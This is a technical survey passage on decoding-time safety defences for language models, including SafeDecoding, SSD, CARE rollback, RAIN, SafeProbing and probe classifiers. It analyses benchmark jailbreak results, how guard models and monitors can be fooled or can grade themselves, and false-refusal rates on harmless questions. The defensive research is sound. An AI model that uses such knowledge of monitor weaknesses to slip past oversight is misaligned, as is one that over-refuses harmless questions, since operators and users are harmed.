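The GPT-4 harm scores can be used to check the refusal-phrase count. If every reply with a refusal phrase were harmless and got the minimum score of 1, the average score could be at most 1 + 4*a*, where *a* is the share of replies without a refusal phrase, even if those replies all got the maximum of 5. For Vicuna with SafeDecoding under the Template attack, *a* is 5%, so the limit is 1.20. The measured average was 1.44, so GPT-4 rated some replies with a refusal phrase as at least somewhat harmful. The difference is small here and in Vicuna's other results.

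The gap between attack success rate and harm score is much larger for Guanaco, another open model. Under the DeepInception attack, SafeDecoding reduced attack success from 100% to 2%, which would imply an average harm score of at most 1.08, but GPT-4 rated the responses 2.54 on average. That is lower than the original 4.34, but the 2% figure badly understates the harm that remained.

Counting refusal phrases was also unreliable without SafeDecoding. Unprotected Vicuna had a 40% success rate under the Template attack, which would limit its harm score to 2.6 if every reply with a refusal phrase were harmless. Its harm score was 3.63, so a model can evidently produce a refusal phrase and harmful content in the same reply.

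Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, reporting that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. They describe such cases as rare, but that is 12.4% of the responses, and they do not say which models produced them. In the example they print, Guanaco apologises and says that it cannot do what the user asks. Then, long after SafeDecoding has stopped influencing the reply, the model offers to provide "a general overview".

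An independent test supports the main result for Vicuna. Wang and colleagues repeated three of the attacks and used Alibaba's Qwen-max model to judge the replies. SafeDecoding reduced attack success from 86% to 0% for GCG, from 80% to 4% for PAIR and from 58% to 0% for DeepInception. The phrase list alone therefore does not explain the protection on these prompts.

SafeDecoding depends on the model having refusals to promote. Dolphin is a version of Llama 2 whose developer removed most of its tendency to refuse. With SafeDecoding, the DeepInception attack still succeeded against Dolphin 100% of the time, and the harm score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. On plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, the attack success rate fell only from 90% to 66%.

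The cost in false refusals is harder to pin down. MT-Bench covers tasks such as writing and mathematics, where a model has little reason to refuse. XSTest, with its dangerous-sounding but harmless questions, is more suitable, and two groups ran it on Llama 2:

| Test | No defence | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, language model as judge | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, refusal phrases | 26.8% | 65.6% |
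| Banerjee and colleagues | 17.8% | 80.3% |

The last row comes from *SAFEINFER*, by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues. Their description of the measure is contradictory, since it says that they counted full compliance as refusal, so the 80.3% deserves little weight. In the first two rows, many replies seem to have opened with an apology and then answered the question. A phrase search counts these replies as refusals and a judge does not, which probably explains the gap between the rows. On the judge's figures, SafeDecoding adds about eight false refusals per hundred borderline questions, a good deal more than the small drop in MT-Bench scores would suggest.

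### Pushing away from a harmful model

SAFEINFER, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, acts at two points. Its first phase changes the network's internal activations, and only the second is a decoding rule. The researchers wrote about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers and one further question. They ran the model on these prompts and recorded the output of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Averaging over the prompts and adding up the heads gave a single vector, SV. During generation, the method adds this vector to the model's hidden state h at one layer, the ninth:

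h′ = h + γ · SV

with γ = 0.5. The second phase uses a form of contrastive decoding. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. At each step, they take the higher of the two models' probabilities for every token and rescale the results into a combined distribution C. The new value of a token is

p − λ · C

where p is its probability in the model after the first phase and λ is 0.99.

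Suppose the main model gives "Sure" 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.40, and the harmful model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The higher value for each token is 0.98 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.71 and 0.29. Subtracting 0.99 times these numbers from the main model's probabilities leaves about −0.10 for "Sure" and 0.11 for "Sorry", so "Sorry" now scores higher. If the two models agree completely, as they might on a harmless question, the rescaled values equal the main model's probabilities and every token keeps 1% of its value. The tokens stay in the same order, so greedy decoding picks the same one as before.

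This formula always produces negative values unless the models almost agree. Both p and C sum to one over the vocabulary, so the new values sum to only 0.01, and negative values must offset any value above that.

Banerjee and colleagues measured attack success on plain harmful questions, using GPT-4 to decide whether a reply raised ethical concerns. They tested each phase alone and both together.

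| Test set | Llama 2, no defence | Vector only | Decoding only | Both | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 59.1% | 34.6% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| HarmEval | 21.6% | 14.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 35.1% | 29.1% |

The decoding phase accounts for most of the safety gain on Llama 2. The vector alone helps on three of these sets but slightly worsens the result on TechHazardQA, and adding it to the decoding phase changes the rates by less than three percentage points. Even with the complete method, Mistral, another open model, still gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the TechHazardQA questions. A method that works on Llama 2 may therefore be much weaker on a model with less safety training.

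The HarmEval row needs the most caution because Banerjee and colleagues created HarmEval, took the training examples for both phases from it, and then tested on it without describing a held-out portion. The other test sets do not have this problem. False refusals on XSTest rose only from 17.8% to 20.1% for Llama 2 and stayed at 5.2% for Mistral, although these figures use the same unclear measure as the 80.3% for SafeDecoding.

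The method also requires the operator to train and keep a model that readily answers harmful questions, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

### A small expert that stays on

Wang and colleagues set out to correct a weakness in SafeDecoding, which protects only the opening of a reply. They first tested how much this matters by replacing the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of each reply with harmful text and letting the model continue. SafeDecoding can do little when the opening is already harmful. On Llama 2 7B, with 20 tokens replaced, 34.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 34.6% with SafeDecoding.

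Running a full-size expert for the whole reply would be slow, so Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) uses a small one, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers trained it to stop and refuse even after a reply has begun harmfully. Because TinyLlama is far less capable than the main model, SSD limits its influence on ordinary questions by using a technique that developers already use to make models faster.

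In speculative sampling, a small model drafts the next few tokens (three in SSD), and the large model checks them all in one run, which is faster than a separate run for each. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement, replaces the token there and starts a new draft. SSD checks the draft against a mixture of both models, so the small expert model also influences which tokens end up in the text.

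This process also produces a measure of agreement at no extra cost. SSD divides the reply into groups of seven tokens and calculates a match ratio for each:

β = drafted tokens accepted / 7

The two models tend to respond to harmless questions the same way, so β is high. When a question is harmful, the large model may comply while the expert refuses, which lowers β. The initial threshold is 0.6, so five matches out of seven count as agreement and four do not.

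The match ratio decides which of two rules SSD applies to the next seven tokens. When the models agree, SSD takes its candidates from the tokens that both rank highly, as SafeDecoding does. If none of the main model's very top choices is among them, SSD falls back on the main model's own list. When the models disagree, SSD pools the top ten tokens from each, because using only the overlap could exclude a refusal token to which the main model gives a low probability.

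Both rules use the formula p + α(p′ − p), with α = 0.3 for agreement and α = 0.8 for disagreement on the Llama 2 models. These values are below one, so the result is a weighted average that can't be negative. For Vicuna the researchers raised the second value to 2, which makes negative values possible again. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix prints the switch the wrong way round, with high agreement leading to the safety rule. The main text and the diagram both give the direction described here.)

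SSD always begins with the rule for agreement, so it writes seven tokens before it can react to a mismatch. It also lowers the threshold by 0.1 after each group in which the rule stays the same, because the two models behave more alike as the text grows. The lower threshold protects ordinary replies but makes the safety rule harder to trigger later in a long answer.

The table below shows the share of attacks that Qwen-max judged successful when the first 20 tokens of each reply were fixed. The last column shows results for the large model after Wang and colleagues retrained it directly to recover from harmful openings.

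| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | not tested | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Decoding alone can evidently transfer much of a small model's safety training to the main model. On XSTest, SSD raised Llama 2's false refusals only from 20.0% to 20.8%, according to the judge. It also cut the time per token by 8% on Vicuna, 11% on Llama 2 7B and 29% on Llama 2 13B. The saving grows with the size of the main model because each run it avoids takes more computation.

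The method lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, from 32.3% to 26.5% for Llama 2 13B and from 81.8% to 75.2% for Llama 3.1. Retraining Llama 3.1 directly lowered its score much further, to 10.3%. Wang and colleagues scored GSM8K by counting words shared with the reference solution, so these scores do not measure exactly how many problems each model solved.

SSD does worse than SafeDecoding against some attacks. On Vicuna, 18% of PAIR attacks succeeded with SSD, compared with 4% with SafeDecoding. The figures were 10% and 0% for GCG, and 8% and 0% for DeepInception. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. The expert must also share the main model's vocabulary, so an operator can't pair every small safe model with every large one. The largest model in their experiments had 13 billion parameters,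 and none of the models was trained to reason before answering.

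## Can text be checked and rewound as it is written?

Most of the rules described so far adjust every reply, even those that would have been harmless anyway. An operator can instead let the model write normally, check the text as it is written, and step in only after a warning. *CARE*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, argues for this approach with a pilot study on Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers first applied contrastive decoding to every token. They subtracted the logits of an uncensored copy of the model, which they had instructed to obey any command. As they raised the strength α from 0 to 1, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. To measure quality, they had GPT-4o compare each reply with its own answer to the same question. On questions that the model had answered safely without correction, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

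The formula explains part of this collapse. It is

z′ = z − α · z⁻

where z⁻ stands for the uncensored copy's logits. When the two models agree, the result is (1 − α)z, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5 that is a temperature of 2, and at α = 1 every token becomes equally likely. The version of contrastive decoding in the previous section adds α · z, so agreement leaves the logits unchanged. The two models in the pilot study never agree exactly, but they should come closest on harmless questions, where correction is least needed. The result therefore counts against this formula more than against always-on correction in general. SSD also acts on the whole reply, and its losses were much smaller, though on different tests.

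### Rollback in CARE

CARE keeps the newest 40 tokens in a hidden buffer, and the user sees only the text before them. After every 20 tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole reply so far, including the buffer. If the guard classifies the reply as unsafe, the system deletes the buffer, returns the network to its earlier state and generates 40 new tokens using a correction method. Every token spends 40 steps in the buffer, so the guard checks it twice before the user can see it.

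The system makes up to five attempts. If the guard rejects the last one too, the system carries on with the reply anyway.

The researchers compared several ways of writing the new tokens, using questions from BeaverTails, a public safety test set. The quality scores below cover all replies, so they cannot be compared with the 64.5 for safe replies alone.

| Method | Harmful replies | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
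|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 | not given |
| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, then ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, then self-critique | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Rewinding alone achieves little, because the model returns to the same prefix with the same probabilities and often writes something similar. Most of the improvement comes from what the system does after rewinding.

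In the self-critique version, which the paper calls introspection, the model receives the request, its own rejected reply, and an instruction to write a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The system cuts this criticism off at 40 tokens and puts it at the start of the new buffer. The criticism is then part of the prefix, so it influences everything that follows.

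Much of the effect may not come from reflection. Inserting only the stock apology and letting the model continue cut harmful replies from 10.06% to 6.09%, about 70% of the full method's gain over ordinary sampling. Opening with "...wait" instead of the apology worked about as well as the full method, at 4.44%. The apology may simply work like the refusal words that SafeDecoding promotes, except that it can appear in the middle of a reply.

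Only the deletion is invisible to the user, although the paper describes the whole process that way. The criticism stays in the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to find where someone lives, and three apologies interrupt the reply.

### A guard that scores its own work

The guard in these experiments was a 13-billion-parameter classifier from HarmBench, a project for testing harmful behaviour. The same classifier supplied the rewards for ARGS and labelled the finished replies as harmful or not. *CARE* reports no other safety evaluator.

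This means the harmful-reply rate measures how often the system failed to satisfy its own guard. With unlimited attempts, the rate could fall to zero however poor the guard was. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the guard flags 120 of them, for a reported rate of 12%. If rollback repairs 75 of the 120, the reported rate falls to 4.5%, a drop of nearly two thirds, while the true rate only halves, from 15% to 7.5%. Some of the 75 repaired replies may also still be harmful, because the guard can miss harm in the new text.

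Guards differ considerably in how well they detect harmful replies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tested ten of them on replies from BeaverTails, and their F1 scores ranged from 62.4 to 86.6. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are harmful with the share of harmful replies that the guard flags. The HarmBench classifier was not among the ten, so its error rate on these replies is unknown.

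The comparison with always-on contrastive decoding is the least fair, because that method never consulted the guard. Comparisons among the rollback versions are fairer. The quality scores come from GPT-4o, so the evidence that selective correction preserves quality is stronger than the evidence on safety. The experiments used BeaverTails questions without added jailbreaks, and the researchers acknowledge that an attack that deceives the guard would prevent the mechanism from activating.

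A mathematical guarantee can have the same weakness. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, propose another rollback method and derive an upper limit on its risk that holds with a chosen probability. They define the risk of a reply y to a request x as

R(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y)

where G is the guard's own score. The limit therefore concerns how often the guard will be dissatisfied. It says nothing about harmful text that the guard scores as safe.

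### Buffer length and delay

The buffer delays every reply, including harmless ones. For a buffer of b tokens and r rollbacks, *CARE* counts the user's wait as

wait = b · (1 + r)

If the system holds back 40 tokens, the user waits for the model to write all 40 before seeing the first word, and each rollback adds another 40. A model that writes 50 tokens per second would start to display text after 0.8 seconds, or after 4.8 seconds if the system used all five rollbacks at the beginning.

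The average wait of 57.06 tokens for self-critique implies an average of 0.43 rollbacks per reply. At least 57% of replies therefore had no rollbacks, and their users waited only for the initial buffer. But the measure excludes the time the guard takes. The guard is nearly twice as large as the model it protects, and a 500-token reply requires about 25 checks.

A faster variant stops checking after the first rollback and applies the correction to the rest of the reply. The new text no longer needs buffering, so the average wait falls to about 40 tokens. With contrastive decoding at α = 1, harmful replies fell to 3.54%, compared with 4.57% for the full method, but quality dropped from 49.63 to 45.41. At lower strengths, the variant was slightly less safe than the full method.

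The researchers also compared two ways of using extra waiting time. They increased the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens with one attempt allowed, then increased the number of attempts from 1 to 28 with a 20-token buffer. Adding attempts stopped helping at about 4.5% harmful replies, while lengthening the buffer brought the rate down to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. That average is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a 60-token buffer with one attempt gives an average of 120 only if the system rewinds every reply. The advantage of a longer buffer is therefore more credible than the exact rate.

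There is good reason to expect such an advantage. If a reply took a harmful direction 50 tokens ago, deleting only the last 20 keeps the tokens where it began, so each new attempt starts from the same bad prefix.

Kang and colleagues' system rewinds to the end of the last complete claim instead of by a fixed length. It treats a claim as complete when the claim has reached a minimum length and the model gives a high enough probability to a full stop, a line break or a similar token. The guard then checks the text, and if it flags a problem, the system deletes only the latest claim. After too many failures, the system adds noise to the model's stored internal state to push it towards different text.

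They also state a theorem that, without the added noise, the method reproduces exactly the distribution of replies that the guard accepts, as long as an unsafe claim makes the whole reply unsafe. A small example contradicts it. Suppose the model writes two binary digits at random, each digit is a claim, and the guard rejects only 11. According to the theorem, 00, 01 and 10 should each come up a third of the time. But when the guard rejects 11, rollback deletes only the second digit, so every reply that begins with 1 ends up as 10. As a result, 10 comes up half the time, and 00 and 01 come up a quarter of the time each.

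The example meets the theorem's condition. The error matters for safety because rollback keeps the opening 1 in half of the replies instead of a third, even though half of all continuations from that opening are unsafe. Rejection sampling, which restarts the whole reply, would get the proportions right but discard more text. A longer buffer would fall between the two methods in both accuracy and the amount of text discarded.

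### Asking the model to check itself

A separate guard is another model to run, and some researchers have tried to do without it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had the model evaluate its own drafts. Their system samples several short continuations and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful. The answer counts as −1 or +1, averaged over two versions of the question with the options swapped. The system then rewinds and explores another continuation, choosing the one with the highest value of

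v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the average score of the continuation, p its probability, n the number of earlier visits to it and N the total number of visits to all the alternatives. The constant c, set to 2, controls how strongly the search favours unexplored text.

Suppose the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. If the system has visited the first once and scored it −1, its value is −1 + 2 · 0.7 · 1/2 = −0.3. The second has no visits and no score, so its value is 2 · 0.3 = 0.6, and the system explores it next despite its lower probability. After enough visits, the system adds the most visited continuation to the reply and starts a new search from there.

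Li and colleagues raised the share of harmless replies from 82.2% to 97.0% on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. When the model instead chose the best of 500 complete replies, the share was only 88.1%. The 7B version improved much less, from 64.4% to 69.3%, probably because its self-evaluations were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The 30B model's self-evaluations were right 81% of the time.

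RAIN searches at every step, not only after a warning, which made generation about four times slower on the larger models. It reduced the success rate of one published jailbreak on Vicuna 33B from 94% to 19%, though Li and colleagues make no claim about attacks adapted to RAIN.

A newer approach obtains the model's verdict without asking a question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, measures how likely such a disclaimer is while the reply is still in progress. The system appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the text and computes the average loss on the words "illegal and unethical":

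L = −(1/m) · Σ log P(dᵢ | text, "Note that this is", d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

where d₁ to dₘ are the tokens of those words. A low loss means that the model considers the words a likely continuation. The system checks a random 20% of decoding steps, and if the loss ever falls below 2.0, it ends the reply and returns a fixed refusal. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

The original model writes the reply, while a fine-tuned copy computes the loss. Zhao and colleagues trained the copy on about 1,000 examples to make the disclaimer likelier after harmful answers and less likely after harmless ones. They then tested seven jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The average attack success rates were:

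| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| SafeDecoding | 67.3% | 80.7% |
| Model evaluates its finished reply | 19.9% | 6.4% |
| SafeProbing | 4.9% | 1.8% |

SafeDecoding reduced the AutoDAN attack's success rate to 0% in its original tests on Vicuna, but when Zhao and colleagues tested it on Qwen, the same attack succeeded 81.2% of the time. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues had to train new experts for the models they tested and used a different judge.

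On Qwen, 71.2% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks succeeded with a single check after the reply was complete. Checking 5% of the steps reduced this to 6.9%. A printed example suggests that a harmless ending can hide the signal. In a harmful reply about identity theft, the loss was 4.37 after the introduction, dropped as low as 0.07 in the middle and rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about security. Checking 5% of the steps made generation 12% slower, and checking 20% made it 48% slower.

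SafeProbing wrongly refused 18 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. Changing the threshold trades missed attacks against false refusals, as the results for Qwen without the extra training show. The attack figures are averages over three of the jailbreaks.

| Threshold | Attack success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24.9% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 15.3% | 15 |
| 2.0 | 9.7% | 23 |
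| 2.5 | 6.9% | 38 |
| 2.0, with training | 6.9% | 18 |

Training therefore bought the protection of the loosest threshold with about half the false refusals.

Unlike the CARE experiments, these used a judge, Llama Guard, that took no part in the defence. It counted 12.1% of ReNeLLM attacks on Qwen as successful. By the same calculation as for SafeDecoding, that would limit the average harm score to 1.48, but a second judge, GPT-4.1, gave an average of 1.82 on a subset of the results. Protection also varied between models. On a smaller set of harmful requests, the DRA attack still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4. None of the attacks was designed to evade the probe, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than these figures suggest.

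### Stopping instead of correcting

SafeProbing and Anthropic's weapons classifiers both end a suspicious reply without trying to repair it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 2026 version of Anthropic's classifiers, in which a linear probe monitors every reply by computing a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The model has already produced those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

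When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. A flag at any point blocks the rest of the reply.

Repeated checking makes false alarms a serious problem. If each of 25 independent checks had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2.5% of harmless replies would trigger at least one false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one unusual token is less likely to stop a reply.

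Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may share a harmless beginning even though only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared beginning towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position t by its averaged score:

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s. If three positions in a harmful exchange have scores of −4, −3 and 2, then at τ = 1 the last one receives 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the beginning as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm.

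The paper compares four designs:

| System | Classifier cost, relative to the previous generation | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the old classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers* put at 23.7% of the compute needed to run the model itself. If the previous generation in this table used about as much, the new system adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the published fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because in this table the previous generation already achieved 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran it again. The newest design refuses slightly more often than the two before it,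 and its main advantage is that it uses less compute. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness.

A classifier can stop a response too late or too early. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. Unless the text is held in a hidden buffer, a user could read harmful text before the classifier flags it.

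Some other guards tend to stop early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared where two streaming guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, stopped with the first unsafe token that people had marked in 300 replies. Both guards often stopped before that token, which the paper attributes to keywords triggering them. But all 300 replies contained unsafe text, so the guards may have correctly predicted it. Only a test on harmless replies could show whether the same behavior causes false refusals.

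A false alarm from the guard does less harm in CARE than in a system that stops the reply. The stopping system withholds the rest of a useful answer, while CARE causes a short wait and perhaps an odd apology. Stopping is safer when the request is harmful, because CARE gives the model several more chances to write something the guard accepts, then lets the reply continue even if every attempt fails. *CARE* suggests a firm refusal after the last failed attempt as a possible improvement, which would combine the two approaches, but does not test it.

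Developers can also train a model to trigger its own rollback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model learns to produce a command that retracts a chosen number of tokens. A separate program removes those tokens from the text shown to the user, but they remain in the model's prefix, whereas CARE erases them from both. The method changes the model's weights, so it is not a decoding heuristic. It still needs something like CARE's hidden buffer to keep users from seeing the text before it is removed.

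## What can a rule that works token by token not do?

Rollback, like blocklists and reweighting, mostly relies on the text written so far. But the right probability for a token also depends on how the reply is likely to continue. The exact rule for choosing safe text accounts for this through s, the chance that the reply will end safely. The rule's derivation shows why s is hard to replace.

### Where the missing term comes from

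Suppose an operator wants the model to write as it usually does, except that the answer must be safe. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of a complete answer y is

P(y | safe) = P(y) · P(safe | y) / P(safe)

Here P(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, and P(safe | y) is the chance that y is safe, which is 1 or 0 if the judge is certain. P(safe) is the chance that an answer sampled from the model for this request is safe, and it is the same for every y.

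The model writes tokens, so the operator needs a version of this target for prefixes. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of all answers that begin with it. Adding up the target over those answers gives

P(prefix | safe) = P(prefix) · s(prefix) / P(safe)

because s(prefix) is the average of P(safe | y) over all the ways the model might continue. Dividing this expression for the prefix plus one token by the expression for the prefix alone cancels P(safe) and leaves the exact rule, which multiplies the model's probability for a token by s(prefix + token) / s(prefix).

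Every candidate token therefore needs its own s, a sum over all its possible continuations. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive the same rule in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* for text that must follow a formal grammar, such as program code. They explain that the usual shortcut for such sums, reusing the results of smaller sums, does not work here because the network's probability for a token can depend on every earlier token, so the calculation does not split into independent parts.

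### Two openings

Suppose a reply has two steps. The model opens with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it goes on to something harmful in 90% of cases, and after B in 10%. The chance of a safe ending is then 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and for the reply as a whole it is

0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.42

The exact rule gives A a probability of 0.6 · 0.1 / 0.42, or 14%. A rule that only blocks the harmful second step does not change the first, so the model still opens with A 60% of the time.

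| Reply | Unchanged model | Exact rule | Blocking the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful ending | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| A, safe ending | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| B, harmful ending | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| B, safe ending | 36% | 86% | 40% |

Both rules produce only safe text here, but blocking distorts the model's distribution over safe replies. The model wrote the safe reply with B six times as often as the one with A. The exact rule keeps that ratio, but blocking makes the reply with A more common. Blocking also forces an ending that the model would have chosen only one time in ten after that opening, and that ending may well read oddly.

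The distortion also affects safety when the filter is imperfect. Suppose the filter recognises only 80% of the harmful endings, by probability. After A, the remaining harmful endings have a total probability of 0.18 and the safe ones 0.10, so 64% of replies that open with A are harmful. Across both openings, 39% of replies are harmful. If the same filter rejected whole replies and the model started again, the share would be 22%, because each rejection gives the model another chance to open with B.

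Park and colleagues observed this kind of trap in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. A standard decoder, which blocks a token only if no valid string can follow it, produced strings ending in 1 30% of the time. Both first digits were allowed and about equally probable, but a reply that began with 0 had to finish as 00000, which does not end in 1.

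Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, show that such blocking is exact only when every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending. They measured the error with total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For strings of balanced brackets written by Qwen3-8B, the distance between the distribution that blocking produced and the exact one reached 0.996. This case is extreme because the model would hardly ever have written a valid string unaided. For small sets of valid JSON, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

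### Estimating how a reply will end

The most direct way to estimate s is to let the model finish the reply many times and count the safe endings. *ProbGuard* (2026) approximates the risk of a partial reply this way, so that a system can stop a reply early. Using the method to choose every token would take far more computation. With ten candidate tokens, 100 trial endings per candidate and a 300-token reply, the system would have to write 300,000 endings to produce one reply.

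Grammar research has produced a version that needs less computation and corrects its estimates as it samples. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts by blocking dead ends and assumes that every other token leads to a valid ending. After each sample, it subtracts the probability of the continuations it blocked. In the two-step example, one sample that opens with A would lower the estimate for A from 1 to 0.1. The next sample would then have a 13% chance of opening with A, close to the correct 14%.

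A real language has far more branches, and the method has to visit them to learn about them. Park and colleagues used Mistral-7B to draw 2,000 samples for each of 36 programming and parsing problems. On one problem, ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for ordinary blocking. On another it did worse, with 69 correct programs against 363, and on some problems its distribution had barely improved after all 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. When there are many different errors, it becomes about as slow as rejection sampling. Harmful text is probably closer to the second case, because people can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

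Grammar is also an easier problem than safety because a parser can determine with certainty whether a finished string is valid and whether a prefix can still be completed into a valid string. No such test exists for safety, so a system has to estimate both how the reply will continue and whether it will be safe. Nie and colleagues prove that, even for grammars, computing the exact probability of a valid ending is #P-hard in general, and no efficient method is known for problems this hard.

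#### Learned estimates

A system can instead train a model to predict s. *ForeSight* (2026) attempts this right after the first token. The target model writes complete replies, an outside judge labels them, and a predictor learns to guess each label from the target model's internal state at that point. The system then needs the compute-heavy trial endings only during training.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* uses a learned estimate with a simple threshold. The rule removes every token whose chance of a safe ending is below c and leaves the proportions of the others unchanged. In the two-step example, a threshold of 0.5 removes A completely, while one of 0.05 leaves A at 60%. No threshold gives the exact 14%. The aim is different, though: the rule tries to leave alone replies that would have been safe anyway, and the paper proves a limit on how often it fails. For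 a single prompt, the share of safe replies that the rule disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

where p is the chance that the model's usual reply is safe. In the example, p is 0.42, so at c = 0.2 the limit is 35%. The true share is 14%, because that is how many of the model's safe replies begin with A. For an ordinary request with p = 0.99, the limit falls to 0.25%, so nearly all safe replies would pass untouched.

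These results assume that the system knows the true chance of a safe ending. When it has only an estimate, the limit on unnecessary changes may fail. The paper restores that limit by tuning the threshold on a separate set of safe replies, but this does not restore the theorem that filtering never makes the model less safe.

The size of the estimation error matters a lot. Suppose a predictor gives A and B safety chances of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The exact formula would then open with A 27% of the time, nearly twice the correct rate. A threshold of 0.5 would still remove A and keep B despite the error. Errors are more likely to affect a threshold's decisions when many tokens have true values close to it.

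Nie and colleagues derive a general limit for the formula that multiplies by estimated chances. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, and the average chance over the permitted tokens is m, the total variation distance from the exact distribution is at most

δ / (m − δ)

Their subject is grammar, but the same algebra applies to safety, and it makes the guarantee weakest when the model is most likely to cause harm. With δ = 0.1 and m = 0.42, as in the example, the limit is 0.31. Under a strong jailbreak, m might be only 0.1, and then even an error of 0.05 gives a limit of 1, which rules out nothing.

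*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. The simple model's structure makes it practical to sum over all its possible continuations, so the method can compute the expected toxicity of what would follow each token. The result is accurate only to the extent that the simple model resembles the original. The tests used GPT2-Large and Gemma-2B, both small by current standards.

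#### Keeping several replies in play

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the dependence on a single estimate. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, extend a group of partial replies one token at a time. A learned "twist" function estimates how promising each partial reply is, and the system copies promising ones and drops others. A perfect twist function would be proportional to s.

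Suppose the system starts ten replies, six with A and four with B. Each A reply has a weight of 0.1 and each B reply has a weight of 0.9, so the totals are 0.6 for A and 3.6 for B. The system then draws ten replies at random in proportion to weight. On average, the new group contains 1.4 replies that start with A and 8.6 that start with B, which matches the exact rule.

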